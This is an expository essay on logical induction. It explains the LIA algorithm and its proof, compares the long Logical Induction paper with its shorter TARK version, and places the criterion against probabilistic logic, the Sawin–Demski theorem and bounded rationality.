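In general, Budgeter divides the order by

max(1, L / (b + V))

where L is the amount the order could lose in a given world and V is the net worth of the trader's earlier trades in that world. Budgeter calculates this for every world that deduction has not ruled out and applies the largest cut.

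The size of the cut depends on today's price, which MarketMaker has not yet chosen, so Budgeter's output is also a formula. The trader in the example would get five shares at 20 cents and all ten at 10 cents or less. If Budgeter instead refused orders that were too expensive, the trader's demand would drop from ten shares to none as the price rose above 10 cents. The order would then not be a continuous function of the price, and Brouwer's theorem would not apply.

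Budgeter also has a stopping rule. If the trader would have been b dollars or more behind without a budget on some earlier day, in a world that was still possible then, Budgeter cancels all the trader's later orders. The trader in the example would have been $4 behind if A were false, so its $1 version never trades again, even if A is later proved. With a $5 budget, it would have bought all ten shares and kept trading.

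Despite this strictness, if a trader can exploit the market, so can some budgeted version of it. The trader's possible losses are bounded, so with a large enough budget, Budgeter never changes the trader's orders and the budgeted version makes exactly the same trades.

Budgeter is the only part of LIA that uses the deductive process. When a sentence is proved, the worlds in which it is false are ruled out, so traders can buy the sentence without risking their budgets, and their orders push its price up. No step in the algorithm sets the price of a proved sentence to $1.

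### TradingFirm: every trader at once

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. TradingFirm therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the program in pair k on the number n, for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid order in time, trader k places that order. Otherwise trader k does nothing. Every trader on the list is therefore efficiently computable, and every efficiently computable trader appears on it, because some polynomial gives its program enough time.

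Only the first n traders take part on day n. TradingFirm runs each of them through Budgeter with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, multiplies the order of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and adds the results into a single order.

There are infinitely many budgets, but TradingFirm only needs to handle finitely many separately on any given day. If trader k can't have lost as much as $10 by today, Budgeter leaves its order unchanged for every budget above $10. TradingFirm can then add the weights for those budgets, 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹¹, 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹² and so on, and count the order once with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹⁰.

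The weights also limit the firm's losses. Even if every version of every trader loses its entire budget, the versions of trader 1 cost the firm 1/4 of $1, 1/8 of $2, 1/16 of $3 and so on, which adds up to $1. The versions of trader 2 cost it 50 cents and those of trader 3 cost it 25 cents, with the amount halving for each later trader, so the firm loses $2 in total.

Suppose that trader 3 exploits the market and never needs more than a $5 budget. The version of it with that budget has a weight of 2⁻⁸, or 1/256. In a world where this version is $1,024 ahead, it contributes $4 to the firm, and the other versions lose at most $2 in total, so the firm is at least $2 ahead. The trader's possible gains have no upper limit, so the firm's don't either. Trader 3 misses the first two days, but this changes its net worth by only a fixed amount. So if any efficiently computable trader exploits the market,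 TradingFirm does too.

### Putting the parts together

Each day, LIA carries out two steps:

1. TradingFirm uses the prices from earlier days to build its combined order.
2. MarketMaker finds today's prices for that order, and LIA adds them to its record.

The steps are not circular, because TradingFirm needs only past prices to construct its formulas. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* describes the algorithm as a mutual recursion, in which prices determine the traders' accounts and the accounts help determine the next prices.

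A small example shows how a proof changes a price. Suppose trader 1 buys one share of A every day, whatever the price, and the other traders do nothing. The weights of trader 1's versions add up to 1/2, so the firm starts by ordering half a share. Suppose also that MarketMaker tries whole-cent prices in order, starting from zero.

| Day | Largest gain allowed | Price of A with no proof | Price of A if deduction releases it on day 3 |
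| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 cents | 0 cents | 0 cents |
| 2 | 25 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 3 | 12.5 cents | 71 cents | 75 cents |
| 4 | 6.25 cents | 75 cents | 88 cents |
| 5 | 3.125 cents | 77 cents | 94 cents |

On day 1, half a share at a price of zero could gain 50 cents, which is just within the limit. On day 2 the limit is 25 cents, so the price has to rise to 50 cents. If there is still no proof on day 3, the version with a $1 budget has only 50 cents left and can't afford a full share at 71 cents. Budgeter cuts its order on day 3 and stops it from day 4. If deduction releases A on day 3, the firm keeps ordering half a share, and the difference between the price and $1 roughly halves every day. (The price also rises without a proof because this example has no sellers.)

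The proof that LIA is a logical inductor is now short. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits LIA's prices. Then TradingFirm exploits them too. But MarketMaker sets the prices against TradingFirm every day, which keeps the firm's net worth below $1 in every world. This is a contradiction, so no such trader exists.

The same argument limits how much a particular trader can win. The firm's net worth is below $1, and the other versions lose it at most $2, so trader k with budget b can contribute less than $3. Dividing by the trader's weight shows that it can win less than 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars on its own. The limit is $768 for trader 3 with a $5 budget, and about 4 × 10³³ dollars for trader 100 with a $10 budget. For a fixed budget, the limit doubles with each place down the list, so LIA's guarantee is much weaker against later traders.

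### The cost of running it

MarketMaker's search is extremely slow. If an order involves ten sentences, there are about 10²⁰ possible lists of whole-cent prices, and MarketMaker has to check each list against up to 1,024 combinations of truth values. Each additional sentence multiplies the number of lists by about 100 and doubles the number of combinations. The limit on gains also halves every day, so whole-cent prices soon become too coarse.

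The search is much easier with a single price. Vovk and colleagues found each forecast by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 and keeping the half that contained the answer. After ten rounds, the interval was less than a thousandth wide. They tested the method on 1,000 random bits, and its forecasts nearly matched those of Laplace's rule, which follows the frequency of ones so far. When 1,000 zeros came next, the forecasts fell fairly quickly.

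Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA "ultimately impractical" and do not give its running time. The running time depends heavily on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and the order in which MarketMaker lists the fractions, and their definition specifies neither. They expect a trade-off between the computing time a logical inductor uses each day and the number of days it needs to reach good probabilities, but they leave the details for later work.

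LIA also has no way to concentrate on a sentence that someone cares about. *variations of the garrabrant inductor* suggests running the traders on that sentence first, and then on other sentences according to how much they influence its price. The post says it would probably be difficult to prove that this helps, and leaves open whether it would work in practice.

A working version nevertheless exists as a Python package. According to its PyPI page, *Logical induction in Python*, the author put simplicity before efficiency. Users supply the traders, because listing every possible program would make even small tests impractical. In the package's example, the first update gives "the sky is blue" a probability of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" a probability of 0. These values are incoherent, since the first sentence implies the second, but the criterion allows any errors in the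 first few days.

### Why no one can say how long to wait

A logical inductor's probability for each theorem converges to 1, but no program can calculate how many days this will take. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this limitation for every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, so a faster algorithm would have it too.

Suppose such a program existed. Given a sentence A and a margin ε, it would output a day f(A, ε), and if A is a theorem, its probability would be above 1 − ε on every later day. One could then find out whether any sentence A is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

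- The first looks for a proof of A.
- The second looks for a whole number b and a day n later than f(A, 1/b) on which the probability of A is 1 − 1/b or less.

If A is a theorem, the first search eventually finds a proof. The second never succeeds, because f guarantees that the probability is above 1 − 1/b on all those days.

If A is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds. But another theorem in the long paper shows that a logical inductor's probability for such a sentence converges to a number below 1. For example, if it converges to 0.97, it eventually stays below 0.98, so the second search can succeed with b = 50 by finding a late enough day.

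One of the searches therefore always ends and gives the right answer. This is impossible, because no program can decide what is provable in a theory of this kind. If the theory proves only true statements about numbers, A could be "program M eventually stops", and the two searches would solve the halting problem by determining whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The function f therefore can't be computable.

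## What the TARK paper cut, kept and added

The TARK paper came out ten months after the long paper and is about a ninth as long. Garrabrant and colleagues devoted it to the criterion and 12 theorems, and referred readers to the long paper for the proofs, the algorithm and the formal definition of a trader.

The long paper sorts its theorems into twelve groups. The table lists them in their original order, with introspection and self-trust in one row.

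| Part of the long paper | What it covers | In the TARK paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aims | 17 things a good reasoner should do | The first 12 |
| Traders | A formal definition based on price formulas | Reference to the long paper |
| Algorithm | LIA, with a proof that it meets the criterion | Reference to the long paper |
| Convergence and coherence | Prices settle, and their final values are coherent | Kept |
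| Timely learning | Prices of theorems approach $1 before the proofs arrive | Main theorem kept |
| Calibration | About 30% of the sentences priced at 30 cents are true | Dropped |
| Statistical patterns | Prices match the frequencies in pseudorandom lists | Dropped |
| Logical relationships | Prices of related sentences fit together before the proofs arrive | Dropped |
| Non-dogmatism | No final certainty without a proof | Kept |
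| Conditionals | A logical inductor is still one after conditioning on a sentence | Dropped |
| Expectations | Expected values of quantities not yet calculated | A short explanation |
| Trust in consistency | Confidence that the axioms will not soon produce a contradiction | A remark after a theorem on halting |
| Halting | Predictions about which programs stop | Two of three theorems |
| Introspection and self-trust | Beliefs about present and future prices | Four of eight theorems |
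| Discussion | Applications, analysis, variations and open questions | Three paragraphs |

The TARK paper has roughly a quarter as many theorems as the long paper, whose appendices prove about 50 results. Most of the theorems it keeps concern the limit, the halting problem, or a reasoner's beliefs about itself. It omits almost all the results about frequencies and about how the probabilities of different sentences fit together on a given day.

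### How far space explains the cuts

The TARK paper had to leave out the algorithm, LIA. Its construction fills about nine pages of the long paper, and the selected proofs after it fill another eight. Without the algorithm, the formal definition of a trader mattered less. The long paper has to specify exactly which formulas traders may use because LIA calculates with them, but readers who only want to know what the criterion requires don't need that detail.

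Lack of space is a weaker explanation for the missing theorems. The long paper's sections on statistical patterns and conditionals are each about a page long, and the TARK paper had room for a paragraph about a friend who can read someone's beliefs with a brain scanner, and for the long paper's comparison of a logical inductor with G. H. Hardy, the rigorous mathematician who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved conjectures.

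Leaving out the price formulas may have made other cuts more attractive. An exact statement of the long paper's theorem on frequencies in pseudorandom lists (the frequency theorem) has to specify which methods of selecting sentences from a list are allowed, and Garrabrant and colleagues define those methods with the same formulas that traders use. Affine coherence, the main theorem on logical relationships, also involves these formulas, because it deals with affine combinations (weighted sums plus a constant, such as 1 − P(A) − P(B)) whose weights can be price formulas. But the TARK paper's theorem on self-trust, a reasoner's confidence in its own later beliefs, also depends on a continuous function of prices, which the authors explain in two sentences. They could have treated the frequency theorem the same way.

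The TARK audience was probably another reason. The long paper notes that introspection is a popular requirement among logicians who study knowledge. Theorems about a reasoner that knows its own beliefs and can handle sentences about its own prices, like χ, suit that audience better than theorems about the digits of pi.

These theorems were not cut for being minor. When MIRI announced the long paper in September 2016, it picked nine properties to represent the work, and the TARK paper omits four of them: affine coherence, learning pseudorandom frequencies, calibration, and closure under conditioning. The current text of the long paper dates from December 2020, but the announcement shows that these four were already there in 2016, so they are not later additions.

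### What someone with only the short paper would miss

The TARK paper keeps the provability induction theorem. If a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. In the long paper, this is a special case of the frequency theorem. Any selection from the list contains only true sentences, so the list counts as pseudorandom with frequency 1 and the price must converge to $1. The TARK paper gives a short direct argument for the special case and leaves out the general result.

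Both papers use a digit of pi to show where standard probability theory fails. The long paper returns to the example with its frequency theorem. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of pi, a logical inductor's probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10%. The TARK paper explains why standard probability theory fails on the digit but has no theorem showing that logical induction succeeds. Its abstract also omits the example, which is in the long paper's abstract.

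The TARK paper cuts the Benford test along with the theorem. *Logical Induction* cites the Benford paper and the paper on unbounded delays as two attempts to make precise the aim of learning statistical patterns. The TARK paper cites neither. It keeps only *Inductive Coherence* from Garrabrant's earlier papers, so a newcomer would learn about only one of the two lines of work that led to the criterion.

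The missing theorem on conditionals is relevant to Demski's two-update problem, the apparent difference between conditioning on a sentence and adding it to the axioms. In the long paper, conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor for a deductive process that includes ψ. The two methods may still give different prices, but both sets meet the criterion. In MIRI's example, a logical inductor that starts with no axioms becomes a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic when it is conditioned on the Peano axioms.

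### Seventeen aims

The long paper lists 17 desiderata, things people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, before it defines a market or a trader. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that nobody knows what would count as a satisfactory solution, so researchers commonly list what a good reasoner should do and then look for connections and conflicts. They trace calibration back at least to Blaise Pascal, and self-trust to David Hilbert's search, around 1900, for a logic that could justify its own methods.

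| | Aim | What it asks of the reasoner | Long paper | TARK paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can calculate and refine its probabilities | Met | Met |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | Its final probabilities are coherent | Met | Met |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Its probabilities roughly fit together before the proofs arrive | Met | Met |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | With nothing better to go on, it follows the frequency among similar claims | Met | Met |
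| 5 | Calibration | Of the claims it gives 30%, about 30% are true | Met | Met |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | It avoids extreme beliefs that have no basis in proof | Met | Met |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | It gives a consistent theory positive probability, even one with infinitely many axioms | Met | Met |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | Given enough time, it predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff induction | Met | Met |
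| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Its conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Met | Met |
| 10 | Introspection | It knows what it knows | Met | Met |
| 11 | Self-trust | It expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Met | Met |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice | Met | Met |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | It approaches certainty about a true general claim as it sees all the examples | Not met | Absent |
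| 14 | Efficiency | It runs fast enough to be useful | Not met | Brief admission |
| 15 | Decision rationality | It spends its computing time on the questions that matter for a decision | Not met | Brief admission |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | It gives sensible answers about what would follow if a theorem were false | Unclear | Brief admission |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | It lets known facts count in favour of a new theory that explains them | Unclear | Brief admission |

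Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only aims 1 and 12, and proved formal versions of aims 2 to 11 from the criterion. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. They modeled their approach on the Dutch book argument, which derives a whole theory of probability from a single rule about betting.

The evidence is good, but it is weaker than a score of 12 out of 17 would suggest, because the authors compiled the list themselves, stated each aim in everyday language, and then chose the formal version to prove. They concede that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm does on some aims, because it may meet them only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly. For example, a reasoner can be badly calibrated for its first billion days and still meet a calibration condition that concerns only the limit.

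Not every aim is obviously worth having, either. On introspection, the long paper notes that a reasoner might reasonably know some things without knowing that it knows them. It is also unclear how many levels of such knowledge to require, since knowing that one knows something is a further thing to know.

The TARK paper lists only aims 1 to 12 and claims to meet all of them. Several of these claims rest on its reference to the long paper, because it omits the theorems behind them. Statistical patterns, calibration and approximate Bayesianism have no theorem of their own in the TARK paper, and approximate coherence has only partial support. For example, suppose a slow program outputs a single number for each n, and let Aₙ be "the output for n is 3" and Bₙ be "the output for n is 4". Provability induction makes the price of "not both Aₙ and Bₙ" approach $1 by day n, but it does not by itself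 stop a market from pricing Aₙ and Bₙ at 80 cents each. Ruling that out requires affine coherence.

A list of 12 aims, all achieved, also gives a different impression from a list of 17 with five failures or open cases. The TARK paper does mention the other cases in a paragraph near the end. It says that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not "think about what to think about", and that nobody knows how well logical inductors handle counterpossible questions or old evidence. But it does not say there that other researchers had set these as aims, and it gives no reasons.

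### The five aims beyond the short list

Gaifman inductivity (aim 13) is the only one of the five that the TARK paper omits altogether. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. Each instance can be proved by simple calculation (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5), so the deductive process eventually releases each one. A reasoner that met aim 13 would approach certainty about the conjecture as the instances came in. A logical inductor does not, because its final price for any sentence without a proof is below $1.

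That follows from non-dogmatism. The long paper adds that no computable method can satisfy both, as Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013. The omitted passage is short, but leaving it out matters because the TARK paper presents non-dogmatism as a strength without mentioning this limitation.

In the long paper, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they did not achieve efficiency, but they also propose an experiment. One would choose a narrow field of reasoning and a small collection of very fast traders, then look for nearly stable prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in many small steps. They leave open the empirical question of whether the resulting program would learn to respect logical patterns. They are encouraged by the history of Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run but whose basic method of weighing many predictors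 is now common in machine learning.

The idea of decision rationality goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1967 asked for a probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. LIA cannot direct its own reasoning, but the long paper suggests that another program could do so and consult a partly trained logical inductor about which mathematical facts are likely to be relevant to a given question. Sometimes the best use of that program's time would be to train the inductor further. The paper describes these ideas as purely speculative.

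Counterpossible questions are a harder case to judge. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, classical logic allows any answer about what would follow if it were false, because everything follows from a contradiction, but the mathematician's answer still seems better than the others.

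There is some reason to expect logical inductors to do well here, because they have to allow for the theorem being false until the proof arrives. If the proof takes a long time, their beliefs about that case are probably reasonable. But Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee of this, and one is hard to get because small errors matter more as P(B) shrinks. If P(B) is 0.01 and P(A and B) is 0.009, the probability of A given B is 90%. As B gets closer to being refuted, both numbers approach zero. Once P(B) is 0.0001, a change of 0.0001 in P(A and B) can move the conditional probability from 0 to 100%, and the criterion allows errors of that size on any particular day.

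The long paper connects counterpossible questions with the design of decision-making algorithms, which the TARK paper's discussion does not do. A deterministic program that chooses among three actions will take only one of them. To compare them, it has to consider what would happen if it produced an output that it logically cannot produce.

The standard example of old evidence is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that the orbit shifts in a way Newton's equations do not explain, and when general relativity explained it, they counted this as strong evidence for the theory. An ideal Bayesian reasoner could never do that, because it considers every hypothesis from the start and immediately draws every conclusion from each observation, so an old fact cannot later raise its confidence in a newly invented theory.

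Logical inductors solve this problem in what the long paper calls a weak sense. They keep getting better at finding patterns in data they have already seen. Einstein's achievement was difficult because he had to invent the theory, and logical induction offers little help with that, since it "invents" theories by running through every efficient method of detecting patterns. The TARK paper reduces this discussion to half a sentence about whether logical inductors "take advantage of old evidence".

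### From an algorithm to a criterion

The title changed from *Logical Induction* to one about a philosophical problem, logical non-omniscience. The category on the preprint server arXiv changed from artificial intelligence (cs.AI) to logic in computer science (cs.LO). The long paper's abstract begins by presenting "a computable algorithm", and the TARK paper's abstract begins with "the logical induction criterion".

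The change of emphasis makes sense for a paper without the algorithm. It also fits the mathematics better, because the theorems apply to every market that meets the criterion, and LIA is just one extremely slow example. Yet Garrabrant and colleagues did not carry the new emphasis back into the long paper. Its December 2020 abstract still begins with the algorithm and is almost identical to the one on their page for the preprint.

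Although the TARK paper moved from AI to logic, a larger share of its discussion is about AI than in the long paper. The long paper suggests that logical induction might inspire new ways of combining experts, replace the all-knowing reasoners of game theory and economics, and help logicians study which systems can trust themselves. The authors also hope that it will help in designing reliable AI systems. The TARK paper keeps only this last application, which takes up its final paragraph.

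The argument is nearly the same in both texts. Any practical AI system that reasons about computer programs, or about its own beliefs and its effects on the world, will use shortcuts and approximations. Garrabrant and colleagues believe that designers will find it easier to make such a system reliable if they can relate the shortcuts to a theoretical algorithm that is known to behave well. Formal logic cannot serve as this theoretical standard because it handles self-reference badly, and probability theory cannot because it does not account for logical uncertainty.

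The long paper supports this with a precedent that the TARK paper omits: Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes, a popular method of training neural networks that can be understood as an approximation to Bayesian inference. The precedent shows that an ideal can guide practice, but not that this one will. Neither paper derives a guarantee for an actual AI system. No program can calculate how long a logical inductor takes to become accurate about a given theorem, so the ideal offers little help to a designer who needs reliable answers by a certain date.

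MIRI's announcement gave a more specific example, in which an AI system watches a person play chess to learn what the person wants, and the person makes an unforced losing move. To avoid concluding that the person wanted to lose, the system needs a model of someone who knows the rules of chess but not everything that follows from them. MIRI suggested that logical induction could provide such a model.

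### Drafts and versions

At first the authors had doubts about publishing the work. In slides dated 6 August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues call the markets "Garrabrant inductors" and the algorithm "LIA2016". The older name for the markets also appears in the title of the forum post *variations of the garrabrant inductor*. When MIRI announced the paper five weeks after the date on the slides, the markets were called "logical inductors".

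An abridged version came out before the TARK paper. MIRI advised readers to start with it in the announcement of 12 September 2016, and the authors' page offered it alongside the full text. It may have been a step towards the TARK paper, but the TARK paper does not cite it and refers to the full version instead.

MIRI also warned that such a large work would still contain "a number of bugs", gave an address for corrections, and noted that its own copy would generally be more up to date than the one on arXiv. The corrections seem to have continued for years. Both papers acknowledge the same people and groups, except that the current text of the long paper adds Alex Appel and a group called MIRIxDiscord, probably for comments made after the TARK paper of July 2017. Anyone who quotes a definition from the long paper may therefore want to check which version it comes from.

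The long paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. The TARK paper cites it by its preprint number, and Garrabrant and colleagues still describe it as a preprint on a later copy of their page.

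## How the papers place themselves against probabilistic logic and bounded rationality

Logical induction draws on two older fields. Researchers in probabilistic logic study how to assign probabilities to logically related sentences, and researchers on bounded rationality study how people and machines should reason when time and memory are short. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss these and other neighbouring fields for about two pages in the long paper. The TARK paper lists fewer, including some that the long paper does not mention.

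### Probabilities in, probabilities out

A passenger is 90% sure that the road is icy and 90% sure that if the road is icy, then the bus is late. The second claim is false only if the road is icy and the bus is on time. How sure should she be that the bus is late?

The philosopher Ernest Adams's probability logic uses the probabilities of premises to derive the range of probabilities that a conclusion can have. When the premises "A" and "if A then B" each have probability 0.9, "A without B" must have probability 0.1, because it is the only case in which "if A then B" is false. That leaves 0.8 for "A and B". The two cases in which A is false share the remaining 0.1 in unknown proportions, so the probability of B is between 0.8 and 0.9.

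Garrabrant and colleagues say that Adams uses deduction to study an unknown probability distribution, while they do the reverse and use probabilities to study unknown logical facts. This is accurate but omits the more basic difference that Adams's method assumes the unknown distribution is coherent. If B were a true sentence about a digit of pi and the axioms of arithmetic were among the premises, the range would shrink to exactly 1, so the passenger could not use the method to express doubt about the digit.

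Markov logic networks, which the computer scientists Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos described in 2006, take a finite list of objects and a list of weighted formulas, and assign a single probability to every possible state of those objects. Each formula has a multiplier (the number e raised to the formula's weight), and a state's probability is proportional to the product of the multipliers of the formulas that are true in it. The table uses a multiplier of 16 for A and 8 for "if A then B".

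| Case | Product of multipliers | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 16 × 8 = 128 | 0.80 |
| A without B | 16 | 0.10 |
| B without A | 8 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 8 | 0.05 |

These multipliers reproduce the passenger's two 90% figures and give B a probability of 0.85. If the network covered 20 roads, each with its own bus, the formulas would apply once to each road. A state that broke the rule on three roads would then be less probable than one that broke it on two.

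According to the long paper, Markov logic networks and logical inductors are both coherent in the limit, but each network is specialised to a restricted subject while a logical inductor covers every sentence of its language. The likeness is loose, because the distribution in the table is coherent from the start, and extra time helps only with calculating it when there are too many cases to list. (Twenty roads give 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion.) The difference in scope matters much more. With finitely many objects, a program can in principle go through every case, which is why a network can be coherent. A program that reasons about all the whole numbers can't do this, and no program can be coherent about arithmetic.

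### From instances to general claims

The bus example contains no general claims. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who began the project of defining probabilities on formal sentences, also left them out because his language had no way to say "for every". Gaifman's 1964 theory covers a full first-order language, which includes "for every" and "there is". It extends probabilities from the sentences without these phrases to all the others.

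*Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) gives the rule that connects quantified sentences to their instances. The probability of "there is an x with property Q" is the limit, as k grows, of the probability of "0 has Q, or 1 has Q, … or k has Q". The probability of "every x has Q" is the limit of the probability that all the numbers up to k have Q.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a coin has two heads and a 90% chance that it is fair. Her probability that the first k tosses all land on heads is 0.1 + 0.9/2ᵏ, so her probability that every toss will land on heads is 0.1. After ten heads in a row, that last probability rises to about 99%. If she had been certain that the coin was fair, it would have stayed at 0 however many heads she saw. Gaifman and Snir call it a form of dogmatism to give a consistent sentence probability 0. They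 prove that less dogmatic probabilities are necessarily more complex to define.

In their framework, the possible worlds differ in empirical matters such as coin tosses but agree about mathematics. Every true sentence of pure arithmetic therefore has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0, so Goldbach's conjecture can't have a probability of 90%. The rule for general claims would lead to the same result anyway. If the conjecture is true, each instance is a theorem and has probability 1. Any finite collection of instances then has probability 1 too, so the limit is also 1. The same reasoning works for more complicated sentences, one "for every" or "there is" at a time. A coherent reasoner who applied the rule to arithmetic would have to be certain of every arithmetical truth, including those that nobody can prove.

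Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use Gaifman's idea of coherence to describe a logical inductor's final prices, but leave out his rule for general claims.

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, keep the rule. They ask the passenger's question in general form: given probabilities for some sentences, what probability should any other sentence have? Their language is higher-order logic, which can also make general claims about properties and functions. The input might include "this coin lands on heads", with probability 1/2, and "all electrons have the same charge", with a probability extremely close to 1. They choose the distribution that agrees with the input and departs least from a prior, as measured by relative entropy. If the prior makes the four cases of the bus example equally likely, this method splits the unknown 0.1 evenly and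 gives B a probability of 0.85, the same as the Markov network.

Hutter and colleagues wanted the prior to follow both Gaifman's rule and a principle they trace to the 19th-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, that probability zero means impossibility. They show that Gaifman's rule conflicts with the strong form of this principle, which gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some model of the axioms. One example is the sentence "Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction". Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot refute this sentence, so the strong principle gives it positive probability. But "there is no contradiction among the first k proofs" is then a theorem for every k, so Gaifman's rule makes consistency certain and gives the sentence probability 0.

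Hutter and colleagues weakened the principle to cover only sentences that are true in models where the language has enough names to tell different functions apart. They constructed priors that satisfy both the weaker principle and Gaifman's rule. Garrabrant and colleagues call the resulting distribution "quite desirable" but object that no program can approximate it.

### The Sawin–Demski theorem

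The objection rests on a theorem that Will Sawin, then at Princeton, and Demski wrote up in July 2013 after a MIRI workshop. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced its release 17 months later. The theorem concerns a reasoner with four properties:

- **Computable approximation:** a program outputs the reasoner's probabilities for each day, and they converge.
- **Non-dogmatism:** the final probability of a sentence is not 0 unless the axioms refute it.
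- **Weak coherence:** the final probabilities obey some basic laws. For example, if one sentence ends at probability 1 and provably contradicts another, the other ends at 0.
- **Certainty about general claims:** if a program can check each instance of a general claim and all the instances hold, the probability of the claim converges to 1.

No reasoner can have all four. To see why, let S be the sentence "for every k, there is a day after day k on which the reasoner assigns S a probability below 1/k".

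Suppose S is false. Then the condition fails for some k, say 100, so S has probability at least 1/100 on every day after day 100. This is a true general claim, and a program can check each instance by running the reasoner for that day. The reasoner therefore becomes certain of the claim. But the claim contradicts S, so the probability of S must converge to 0, which is impossible if it never falls below 1/100 after day 100.

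So S is true, and its probability must fall below 1/k for every k. Since the probabilities converge, their limit is 0. The reasoner is therefore dogmatic, because it ends up ruling out a sentence that its axioms, being true, can't refute.

According to the abstract that MIRI published, a reasoner that becomes certain of all the simpler general claims must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true sentences of the form "for every x, there is a y such that …", where a program can check the part after "such that". The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it says that above every number there is a pair of twin primes.

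The long paper's objection to Hutter and colleagues is therefore correct. No program's answers can converge to their distribution, though it may still describe an ideal well.

Logical induction gives up certainty about general claims and keeps the other three properties. Its stronger form of non-dogmatism already rules out such certainty for claims without a proof. The Sawin–Demski theorem shows that a weaker form, which only forbids giving true sentences probability 0, would not have avoided the problem.

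Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, and a program searches through the even numbers for a counterexample. One of the halting theorems in the TARK paper implies that the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "the search succeeds within f(n) steps" approaches zero as n grows, for any computable function f, however fast it increases. The inductor comes to expect no counterexample within any range that a program can calculate, but it keeps some probability for one beyond all such ranges. A careful mathematician without a proof would probably do the same, so logical inductors seem to give up the right property.

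Gaifman and Snir's trade-off between dogmatism and complexity also appears in the comparison between logical induction and Solomonoff induction. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor's final prices give positive probability to the set of bit sequences that encode a complete extension of Peano arithmetic. Solomonoff induction gives that set zero probability, but its probabilities are easier to define.

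### Which bookie may bet?

Work on bounded rationality starts from a complaint about the cost of computation. In 1967 Leonard Savage considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply with her theory of probability, she must compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The summary of Hacking (2012), *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reissue of a 1967 paper, opens with this case. Suppose the prize is $10 and the computation costs $50. A guess wins one time in ten and is worth $1, while computing first loses $40. She should guess, but a coherent person cannot regard her bet as a guess, because she already gives one digit probability 1.

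I. J. Good had proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950. The philosopher Ian Hacking's version relies on what he called personal possibility. As Skipper and Bjerring explain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, something is personally possible for someone if she does not know it to be false, so her probabilities need to respect an implication only if she knows that it holds. Hacking did not require her to draw even the simplest consequences of what she knows, because he thought that any such requirement would lead back towards omniscience. To constrain her probabilities, he appealed to a Dutch book argument in which the bookie knows no more than she does.

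Ellery Eells objected that this bookie is too weak. If a person has not noticed that her probabilities are incoherent, a bookie on her level has not noticed either, so she counts as rational as long as she remains unaware. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) gives an example of an inexcusable error, being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Under Hacking's rule, someone who fails to notice this error has done nothing wrong.

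The logical induction criterion meets this objection because the bookie's abilities do not depend on what the reasoner has noticed. A simple program can compare the two prices, buy shares of "sunny" and sell the same number of shares of "sunny and windy". If "sunny and windy" keeps costing at least a cent more, the program makes at least a cent each time, without risk, so a logical inductor must eventually correct the error. Garrabrant and colleagues call Hacking's methods unsatisfactory but close in spirit to their own. Their main improvement is this change to the bookie.

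Eells also criticised the philosopher Daniel Garber's proposal for solving the problem of old evidence by letting people learn logical facts. Garber restricted a person's probabilities to sentences relevant to the problem at hand, and treated "theory T implies fact E" as an indivisible sentence that the person could be unsure of. Eells replied that even a small language contains logical truths too long for anyone to recognise, and that Garber's theory still required certainty about them.

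Like Garber's proposal, logical induction treats sentences that begin with "there is" as indivisible until deduction reveals how they are related. Eells's reply is weaker against logical induction, because a logical inductor does not have to recognise a long logical truth by any particular day. The assumption that such truths are recognised immediately is instead part of the rule for judging traders, which counts a share in any sentence that is true purely because of "and", "or" and "not" as worth $1 in every world from day 1, however long the sentence is.

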